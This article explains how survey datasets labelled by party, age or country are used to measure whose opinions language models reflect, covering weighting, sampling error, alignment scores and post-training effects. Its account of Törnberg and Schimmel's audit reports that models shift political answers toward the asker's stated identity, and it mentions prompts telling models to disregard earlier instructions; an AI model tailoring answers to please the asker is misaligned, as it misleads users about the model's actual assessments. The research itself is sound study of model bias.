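# Labelled subpopulation datasets for measuring whose opinions and personas language models represent

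## What a labelled dataset contains and what it is used to claim

A labelled subpopulation dataset contains survey answers, ratings or test responses, each labelled with an attribute of the person who gave it, such as party, age band, country or personality score. Pollsters and psychologists gathered much of this material to learn about people. In recent years researchers have also used it to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model the same questions and measure how close its answers are to each group's.

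Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a model's answers have to be compared with people's. A model's answer about gun laws will be closer to some people's views than to others', and it is hard to predict whose. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, attribute this difficulty to the number of people who shape a model, including the internet users who wrote its training text, the crowdworkers who rated its replies, and its designers. To measure whose views models reflect, they built OpinionQA, a dataset made from 15 American opinion polls.

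In June 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked 3,488 U.S. adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Overall, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent felt both equally, 9 percent were more excited and 1 percent did not answer (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) splits the same answers by age. Among adults under 30, 55 percent were more concerned and 11 percent more excited. Among those 65 and over, 59 percent were more concerned and 4 percent more excited. When a chatbot answers the same question, we can ask which of these people, if any, its answer resembles.

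### From individual records to a group's answer

The file behind such percentages has one row per respondent. Each row holds the options the respondent chose, their group labels (such as age band, party and religion) and a survey weight, which sets how much their answers count. Surveys use weights because the people who answer a poll never match the population exactly.

Suppose six people under 30 answered the AI question. Four of them have a university degree, but in this invented population only 40 percent of people under 30 do. Graduates make up 67 percent of the sample and should make up 40 percent, so each gets a weight of 40/67, or 0.6. The two non-graduates make up 33 percent of the sample and should make up 60 percent, so each gets a weight of 1.8.

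| Respondent | Degree | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | More concerned | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | More concerned | 0.6 |
| 3 | Yes | More concerned | 0.6 |
| 4 | Yes | More excited | 0.6 |
| 5 | No | More concerned | 1.8 |
| 6 | No | Equally both | 1.8 |

In a plain count, 67 percent of the group (four of six) are "more concerned", 17 percent "equally both" and 17 percent "more excited". An option's weighted share is the total weight of the group members who chose it divided by the total weight of all members, here 6.0. This gives 60 percent (3.6/6.0) for "more concerned", 30 percent for "equally both" and 10 percent for "more excited". Weighting alone nearly doubles the share for "equally both". These three weighted shares are the group's answer distribution, which researchers compare with a model. Santurkar and colleagues define it this way, with equal weights where a survey supplies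 none.

Pew's real weights correct for many attributes at once. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the steps for the June poll. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of entering the panel. Statisticians then adjust the weights until the sample matches outside benchmarks, including census figures for age by gender and race by education, and the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election. Finally, they trim the most extreme weights. Pew also invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, to get a more precise estimate for a small group, and used the same procedure to weight them back down to their share of the population.

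Weighting can correct a sample only on characteristics that the benchmarks cover. The cumulative response rate, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage since recruitment, was 3 percent. If young graduates who stay on a panel feel differently about AI from those who decline to join, weighting by education will not reveal the difference.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who skip a question. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, drop them and rescale the remaining answers to 100 percent, which would turn Pew's totals into 53, 38 and 9. Santurkar and colleagues set refusals aside and compare them separately. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses each group's normalized distribution as the "ground truth" for scoring models, whether the group is Democrats, women or the residents of one of 26 countries. These distributions are estimates, and rough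 ones for small groups.

### Why groups need many members

Sampling noise is the error that comes from asking only some of a group's members. If a share p of the group holds a view and a poll reaches n members at random, the share in the poll will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. If 60 percent of the group holds the view and the poll has 100 respondents, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. About 95 percent of such polls would land within two standard errors of the true share, which is roughly 50 to 70 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents.

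Sampling error affects how a model's score should be read. A model that reproduced a group's true 60/40 split perfectly would still appear to be off by about 4 points on average when measured against a sample of 100 people, and a slightly wrong model could beat it by luck. Comparisons between groups are noisier still, because both groups' estimates have sampling error. To distinguish the 55 percent figure for young adults from the 59 percent figure for older ones with the usual 95 percent confidence, a pollster would need nearly 1,200 people in each group, even before allowing for weights. The June poll had 3,488 people across four age bands. McClain and Park accordingly describe the two groups' concern as on par.

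Weighting reduces precision further, because a few people with large weights can swing the result. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the six invented respondents, this is 36/7.92, so they provide about as much information as 4.5 equally weighted respondents. Weighting has the same effect in real polls. In a survey of 6,637 people, Pew Research Center (2019) reported a margin of error of 4.0 points for its 1,518 Black respondents, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of that size. For the 355 Asian respondents, the margin was 7.8 points.

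Crossing labels shrinks groups quickly. OpinionQA has four age bands, four regions and twelve religious categories. If the 2,524 respondents in its smallest poll were divided evenly, each age band would have 631 people and each combination of age and region would have 158. Adding religion would create 192 cells of about 13 people each, with a standard error of almost 14 points on a question that splits 60/40. Real cells are far more uneven. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (April 2026), a poll of 3,592 people included 681 Catholics, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, but only 194 Hispanic Catholics, with a margin of 8.1. The poll's 177 atheists, spread evenly over four age bands and four regions, would come to about 11 per cell.

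Most comparisons use one label at a time because combining labels quickly leaves too few respondents in each group. The twelve attributes recorded in OpinionQA allow nearly 83 million combinations, and its largest poll had 10,221 respondents. Anyone who asks a model to answer as a widowed Catholic woman over 65 from the Midwest, with a given income and party, will usually find no measured group to compare its answers with. With a single label, however, a gap between Democrats and Republicans may partly reflect differences in age, religion and income.

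### Where the labels come from

Labels most often come from self-report, and the answer options affect who is counted in each group. OpinionQA sorts people into Republicans, Democrats, independents and "something else". In its published margins of error for the June poll, Pew instead combines Republicans with people who lean Republican, and likewise for Democrats, which leaves very few respondents outside the two groups. This choice alone can change a model's measured distance from "Republicans".

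People also misreport, sometimes deliberately. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 people through a poll that anyone could join for a reward. The poll asked whether they had done four impossible or near-impossible things, such as visiting the International Space Station or using Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. Eighteen percent claimed at least one. The rate was 22 percentage points higher among people who called themselves Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white respondents, and it was also unusually high among self-described 18- to 29-year-olds. Mercer thinks that insincere respondents tend to claim these identities, probably falsely in many cases, and that real young or Hispanic people are not worse at answering surveys. In a dataset built from such a poll, a model's fit to "young adults" would partly be its fit to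 people clicking at random. Pew's own panel, which recruits by post from random addresses, largely avoids this problem.

Automated answers are a newer worry. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found no such infiltration yet, though two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies.

Cross-national datasets mostly label respondents by the country where they were interviewed. This label is rarely wrong about where someone lives, but it is easy to read too much into it. A respondent may have grown up elsewhere or may not share the language and traditions of most people in the country, and a national average can hide disagreements within a country that are larger than those between countries.

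A label can also be based on a test score, as when researchers use a questionnaire to sort people into high and low extraversion. A person's score can vary from one sitting to the next, and any cut-off puts some people with nearly equal scores into opposite groups. The evaluation may also be circular if the questions that produced the label closely resemble those used to test the model.

Some projects infer the label from an online community. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes OpinionGPT, whose developers used Reddit data to adapt a model to different genders, regions, age groups and political views. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists another project that trained models on partisan Twitter data. Such sources offer far more text than any poll, but the people who post are a self-selected and talkative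 part of the group, and opponents and jokers post in the same places. These sources also have no survey weights to correct for any of this.

### What researchers ask the model to do

The model whose answers are compared with people's may be a base model or a post-trained model. Developers create a base model by training it to predict how text continues across a vast body of documents. They then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the replies they prefer, to produce a post-trained model, the kind most people use as a chatbot. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) liken a base model to an author who can write many characters, and argue that chatbot users are mainly dealing with one character, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a base model's answer to a poll question reflects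 a mixture of possible speakers, while a post-trained model's answer reflects a character shaped by its developers.

A default answer is the model's answer to a prompt that contains the question and its options but names no person or group. Researchers get a distribution of default answers either by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the options or by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

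A persona prompt adds an identity. Santurkar and colleagues supply it in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question ("In politics today, do you consider yourself a..."), as a short self-description, or as an instruction to answer as if one were a Democrat. The form depends partly on the type of model. Because a base model continues documents, Grief-Albert and colleagues give it the transcript of an interview in which the participant has already mentioned the attribute. They instruct a post-trained model to simulate such a participant. When two models differ under persona prompts, some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts.

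### Three claims

Researchers use these comparisons to support three different claims, and evidence for one can leave the others wide open.

One claim is that a model's default answer resembles a particular group's. Suppose a model with no persona puts 57 percent on "more concerned". That is 2 points from young adults and 2 points from the over-65s, so this option can't show which group the model resembles. The "more excited" option separates the two groups a little better, but a convincing case needs many questions on which the groups clearly disagree, and a gap between the model's distances to them that exceeds sampling noise. The claim also needs a date, because only 39 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2024, against 55 percent in 2026. An unchanged model that matched young Americans in 2024 would now miss them by 16 points. Santurkar and colleagues also point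 out that one default distribution can't match every group when the groups contradict each other. Even a close match in percentages doesn't give a model standing to speak for a group.

Another claim is that a model can imitate a group when a prompt names it. A good score for each group is not enough to support this claim, because a model that returned 57 percent under both the young and the old persona would come close to both groups' figures while showing no sensitivity to age. The test has to include questions on which the groups differ, and the model's answers have to differ in the same direction and by about the same amount. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation, in which the model answers many times as an individual and the researcher adds up the results, from estimation, in which the model directly writes out its predicted percentages. A model that has seen the poll might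 correctly state that 55 percent of young adults are more concerned, but this would be weak evidence that it can produce a hundred varied and believable young respondents.

The most ambitious claim is that a set of model outputs, whether from repeated runs, many personas or many different models, resembles a population. Some companies now ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people, a practice that Pew Research Center discusses under the name "silicon sampling". Matching the totals for each question would not establish this claim, because a population also has patterns in how each person's answers relate to one another. In the June poll, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71 percent expected it to lead to fewer jobs. From those totals alone, the share of people who hold both views could be anywhere from 23 to 52 percent. In a poll the same person answers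 both questions, so the true overlap can be counted. Simulated answers could match both totals exactly and still get the overlap wrong by more than 20 points.

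## Comparing default answers with United States opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects ranging from guns, race and religion to driverless cars and household money. Much of the later American work reuses OpinionQA's questions, its scoring method or both.

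Pew's respondents answered a whole questionnaire in order, but the team gave models each question on its own. They therefore rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones, and dropped those whose wording depended on a respondent's previous answer. When Pew asked one question about a list of items, such as how much various things affect a person's happiness, the team made each item a separate question. Otherwise they kept Pew's wording. They calculated answer distributions for all respondents together and for 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and residents of the South.

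### Reading an answer from the model's probabilities

The prompt consists of the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities for the letters A, B, C and so on, without having the model generate any text, and rescaled them to sum to one.

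The paper's example uses a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, received the question with a prompt that described the respondent as a Democrat. Its log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Exponentiating and rescaling these gives 55 percent, 45 percent and almost zero for the other two.

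This procedure gets a whole distribution from a single query, but the distribution can be incomplete. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens, and the interface from AI21 Labs, the other developer in the study, returned only 10. When an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had. A model may also assign probability to tokens other than the answer letters. The letters together held at least 30 percent of the probability on average, and much more in models trained with human feedback. So for some base models, the method may discard most of what the model would have written.

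The researchers handled refusals separately because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so there is no sensible way to measure its distance from the other options. Models rarely chose it, in some cases only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Developers generally encourage models trained with human feedback to avoid contentious issues, yet these models refused less often than the base models did.

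### Scoring the match

To compare two distributions, Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 to N in order and compute the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability times distance that someone would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when one side puts everything on the first option and the other puts everything on the last. For a set of questions Q, the alignment score is

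A = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − W/(N − 1)]

where W is the distance on each question and the sum runs over all questions in Q. A score of 1 means that the distributions match exactly on every question. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", they place it at the average position of the others.

Take one question with four options and a group that splits 40/30/20/10. The table compares three invented responders with it.

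| Responder | Distribution (%) | Distance W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that favors the second option | 10/60/20/10 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| A uniform responder | 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| A model that always picks the first option | 100/0/0/0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

For the first model, 30 percent of the probability has to move one step, from the second option to the first, which gives a distance of 0.3. Dividing by 3 gives a loss of 0.10. For the uniform responder, it is easiest to compare running totals after the first, second and third options. These are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the group and 25, 50 and 75 percent for the uniform responder. The differences of 15, 20 and 15 points add up to a distance of 0.5. For the model that always picks the first option, 30 percent of the probability has to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps, which gives a distance of 1.0.

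The ranking depends on the distance measure. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options and would put the uniform responder (0.20) closer to the group than the model that favors the second option (0.30). Santurkar and colleagues rejected measures of that type because, if everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be no closer to the group than one that always answered "not at all".

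Alignment scores also bunch toward the top of the scale. The worst possible answer to this question, putting everything on the last option, still scores 0.33, and a responder with no opinion scores 0.83, so a high score is weak evidence of resemblance. It makes more sense to compare one model's scores for different groups, where gaps of a few hundredths can be meaningful.

### What the first models' answers looked like

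The nine models in the original study came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. All are now obsolete, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

Santurkar and colleagues define a model's "representativeness" as the alignment score between its default answers and those of a population. Each of the 60 groups matched the overall public more closely than any model did, partly because each group's members are also part of the public. But most models agreed with the public only about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

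The base models resembled one another and came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. The researchers suggest that the models were similar because their developers trained them on similar snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. But AI21's feedback-trained model still behaved much like a base model, so human feedback does not seem to produce a liberal lean automatically.

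The makeup of the people giving feedback may be part of the explanation. OpenAI had described the crowdworkers who rated its models' answers as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. People over 65 were also among the groups that every model matched poorly, along with widowed people, Mormons and those who attend religious services often. This overlap is suggestive, but it is a correlation drawn mainly from one company's models. The base models, which no crowdworker had yet rated, also matched older people poorly.

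The newest model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, which is more agreement than any real group shows. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent. The researchers artificially sharpened each group's distribution until nearly everyone in it gave the most popular answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers converged on these sharpened versions of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, although it left out the Democrats who gave any other answer.

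### Steering and consistency

The researchers also tested whether naming a group in the prompt would close the gaps. They chose 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree, and tried all three of their persona prompts on each question. Most models, though not the small model ada, moved somewhat closer to the group they were asked to imitate. The improvement was similar for all groups, so each model still matched the same groups badly. The model text-davinci-002 had the smallest gap between groups when given these prompts.

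Even these modest gains are probably slightly overstated, because for each question Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. A researcher without the poll results could not make that choice.

The researchers also measured consistency, or how often a model matches the same group across topics. They sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and found the group that each model matched best overall. A model's consistency is the share of topics on which that group is also the best match. For example, a model that was closest to liberals overall and on 14 of the 23 topics would score 14/23, or 0.61. The models' actual scores were fairly low. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal in general but closer to conservatives on religion.

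The measure is rather crude, because it counts a near-tie between moderates and liberals as a complete change of side. Some topics also have few questions. Religion has 12, compared with 198 on news, social media and privacy.

Santurkar and colleagues ask developers to treat OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark to maximize. A model that reproduced public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices, and a model that could imitate any group on request might help create echo chambers. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match the opinions it expresses in ordinary conversation.

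### Whether the lean persists

Researchers have since found the same liberal lean in newer models. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 1,506 OpinionQA questions and scored the option probabilities in the same way. The model scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, 0.717 for liberals and 0.660 for conservatives, and 0.688 for the public as a whole.

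On a four-option question, the gap of 0.047 between the parties is equivalent to moving about 14 percent of the answers by one step. The gap is averaged over many questions that hardly divide the parties, so it understates any lean on the questions that do.

The broadest rerun also shows a weaker Democratic lean across all questions than on those that most divide the parties. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They calculated the share of questions on which each model's answers were closer, by Wasserstein distance, to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. A model with no lean would be at about 50 percent. All six were between 57 and 63 percent on the full set, and between 75 and 82 percent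 on the 293 questions where the parties differed most.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built a single left–right scale from answers to 46 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Strong Democrats average about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. The researchers then asked models to answer as "a U.S. voter", without naming a party. In the revised version of the study, which includes GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the most conservative models, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

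The prompt in that study mentions a voter, so these are not quite default answers. When the researchers removed the role and asked only "Do you support or oppose", the answers agreed well with the originals, with an average kappa of about 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The choice of comparison group strongly affects how partisan a model looks. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked the same models to vote on bills in Congress, the models landed between the two parties on the main partisan dimension. They looked much more liberal when compared with ordinary voters.

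The lean also varies by issue, as it did in 2023. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The most liberal positions were mostly on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

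Newer models appear more politically consistent than the OpinionQA consistency scores suggested. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then computed the variance for each person and each model. The variance ranges from 0 for someone who always takes the same side to 1 for someone who splits evenly between the two. The models averaged 0.60, which made them about as consistent as strong partisans, who averaged 0.61, and more consistent than most voters, whose median was 0.79. A score of 0.60 corresponds to taking one side on roughly 82 percent of the questions.

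Recent evidence on age is more limited. The two 2026 reruns with Pew questions report only party and ideology. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports results by age, but its models had been given each respondent's personal details. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini all made their largest errors for people aged 56 and over. On a question about vaccine safety, all three predicted Republicans' answers less accurately than Democrats'. These results fit the early pattern, but the models were predicting the answers of individuals described to them, and a model could get those wrong whatever its default answers were.

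### Who is asking, and in what form

A default prompt doesn't identify the person asking, so Törnberg and Schimmel tested how adding a sentence about the asker's politics changes the answers. On the 500 most partisan questions, the six models' default answers had been closer to Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

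Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI barely changed their answers. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect the models already assume such a person is asking. When asked to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75 percent of the time for an unidentified asker, 87 percent for a progressive and 19 percent for a conservative. They attribute part of the measured lean to the models tailoring their answers to an assumed liberal academic.

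The shift is large and appears in all six models. A milder version appeared when askers said only that they worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which suggests that the shift does not come only from the models treating "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a Republican.

The explanation is less certain. A model that leaned left by default and tended to agree with whoever was asking would show the same asymmetry, because its answers could not move much further left for a progressive asker. Models that leaned further left did move further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), but there were only six models, and those furthest left also had the most room to move right. The models' guesses about the asker are also weak evidence, because each model gave its guess and its own answer together, and one may have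 influenced the other. The experiment does show that a default score describes a model's answers to an unidentified asker, and that those answers can be a poor guide to the ones a self-described conservative would get.

The multiple-choice format also affects how models answer. When asked directly for their view on abortion, most assistants reply that they don't hold personal opinions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that survey questions prevent this reply by making the model choose an option. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which used open conversation, most models often declined to give their own view, whereas refusal rates in OpinionQA were only 1 to 2 percent. Similarly, when Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several stopped taking positions.

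The lean can still appear in free text. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated AI systems' written responses on political issues. Most models' default responses won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, although the pattern varied substantially by issue. These results support only the direction of the survey findings, because approving of a written reply differs from agreeing with a poll answer. Readers may also react to the reply's tone or to what it leaves out.

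*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to an abstract Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 actual Swiss referendums. The models showed the familiar lean to the left on the questionnaire but clustered around the center on the referendums, and a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. Only nine models took the referendum test, and Swiss ballot measures are very different from Pew's questions. Still, these results are a reason to describe the American finding narrowly, as a lean toward Democrats when current models have to choose an option in a survey of policy opinions.

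### How post-training moves the answers

If the lean came from the internet text that models learn from, base models should have it too. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the questions from 2022, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the political center, while the base version of Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats. Post-training moved all three close to strong Democrats, shifting Qwen by 3.4 points on the scale, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. The base models also mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter, while the post-trained versions were as consistent as strong partisans.

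But a base model's multiple-choice answers are hard to interpret. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked the first option. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem by having models reply in their own words and using another model to sort the replies into Pew's answer categories. They tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts on 59 questions from one of the polls in OpinionQA. Converted to the OpinionQA scale, the base models' scores averaged 0.85 to 0.86 and the post-trained models' scores 0.77 to 0.81, over seven conditions that included one with no group named. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording. This supports the early finding that post-training narrows the range of answers, without relying on answer letters.

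A little training is enough to shift a model's political lean. Graham and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of inoffensive questions and answers, then gave them the OpinionQA questions. They trained one pair on 200 economics answers written from either a free-market or a left-leaning viewpoint. They trained another pair on 100 answers about music, which favored either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop and contained no politics.

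| Version of GPT-4.1 | Score for Democrats | Score for Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |
| Free-market economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.076 |
| Country music | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.058 |

The separate columns are more informative than the gap. Left-leaning economics widened the gap by moving the model away from Republicans, without making it a better match for Democrats. Free-market economics brought the model closer to Republicans without weakening its match with Democrats. A model can therefore become more one-sided without becoming more representative of the side it favors, much as text-davinci-003 did with liberals. The left-leaning versions moved most on topics that included guns, economic inequality and sexual harassment, and barely moved on automation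 and trust in science.

These experiments show that training can shift a model's answers, but not how the mix of opinions in the training data relates to the result. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied that mix directly. They used three pairs of groups from the OpinionQA polls: Democrats and Republicans (including people who lean toward either party), college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. That left 200 questions for party (about one in seven of all OpinionQA questions), 156 for education and 104 for religion.

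They used half of the questions in each set for training, after rewording each one in 25 ways, and held back the other half. They built 11 versions of the training data. The first used only one group's most common answer to each question, the last used only the other group's, and the nine in between mixed the two in steps of 10 percentage points.

Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went through up to three kinds of training on these data:

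- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the answer given in each example.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model a chosen and a rejected answer, here one from each group, and makes the chosen one more likely.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question, here eight, and rewards those that match a target.

Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some stopped there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Before this training, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues did not treat those answers as preferences.

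A trained model was scored by taking its most likely answer to each question and counting the matches with each group. If it gave the Democratic answer 60 times, the Republican answer 20 times and some other answer 20 times, its agreement with Democrats would be 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75, which leaves out the other answers.

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. Averaged over the training sequences and the uneven mixtures, their agreement with the favored group was 5 to 14 percentage points above that group's share of the data, depending on the model and pair of groups. On the held-back questions, the answers moved in the same direction but usually by less than the mixture would suggest. They changed mostly as the favored group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent, and leveled off outside that range.

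Part of this exaggeration could come from the scoring. If a model learned a 70/30 mixture perfectly and gave 70 percent of its probability to the Democratic answer on every question, that would always be its most likely answer, and its agreement score would be 1.0. Liu and colleagues still found exaggeration when they repeated the analysis with full answer distributions, although they caution that the ranking of the training sequences may change. By the main measure, models whose training sequence ended with GRPO exaggerated least. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data.

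The researchers then tried to undo the partisan lean in versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could make the most partisan models neutral.

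Two models with the same default score could also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which the score alone would not show. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favoring Democrats, 39 percent of the Democratic answers flipped if the model had been neutral after the first stage, compared with 14 percent if it had favored Democrats from the start.

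These results make the crowdworker explanation of the early lean more plausible, since they show that a moderate imbalance in the opinions a model learns from can become a larger one in its answers. They don't show that this happened at OpenAI or anywhere else. The models were small, and they were trained on survey answers, which convey opinions much more directly than ratings of chatbot replies do. But the exaggeration persisted when the researchers mixed in general training data, and also when they started from models that had already been through post-training.

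A political lean can also spread through training data that contain no political questions. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from each of three test sets, covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and puzzles about what a sentence refers to. They trained smaller models on those answers, then asked those models the poll questions. In every combination of test set, training sequence, group pair and smaller model, the smaller model's answers shifted toward the group the larger model favored. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so a small model's default answers may partly reflect another developer's choices.

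## Comparing answers with surveys from many countries

OpinionQA can show which Americans a model resembles, but many chatbot users live elsewhere. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic survey of values and beliefs that began in 1981. Most of the questions are about politics and policy or about particular countries and regions.

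For each question, the researchers calculated the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. They then recorded the probability that one Anthropic model assigned to each option. The model's training text was mostly English, and most of the people who gave feedback on its replies were North Americans. Anthropic also trained it on a set of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

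To compare the model with a country, Durmus and colleagues used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let p be the model's distribution, q the country's, and m the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity on one question is

S = 1 − √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

where both sums run over the options. Each sum measures how far one distribution lies from the average. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no option in common score 0. A country's overall score is its average over questions.

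One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The table shows the similarity for three countries, on the simplifying assumption that everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy.

| Respondent | Chose "a strong economy" (%) | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.35 | – |
| United States | 41.2 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08 | 0.22 |

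The model's answers are closest to the Americans' here, but still differ from theirs by 40 percentage points. "Most similar to the United States" only describes how countries rank, so the top-ranked country can still be a poor match.

Like total variation distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) object to it for that reason in *WorldValuesBench*. The choice of measure seems to matter less in practice than this objection suggests. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) scored eight models with both the Wasserstein-based OpinionQA measure and a Jensen-Shannon one, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.93.

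When the prompt named no country, the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think the English training text and North American feedback probably caused this. But they also found that the amount of training with human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, which is some evidence against feedback being a cause.

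### Naming a country in the prompt

In a second condition, the researchers asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers generally became most similar to those from the country named. By this measure alone, the model seems to imitate people from those countries successfully.

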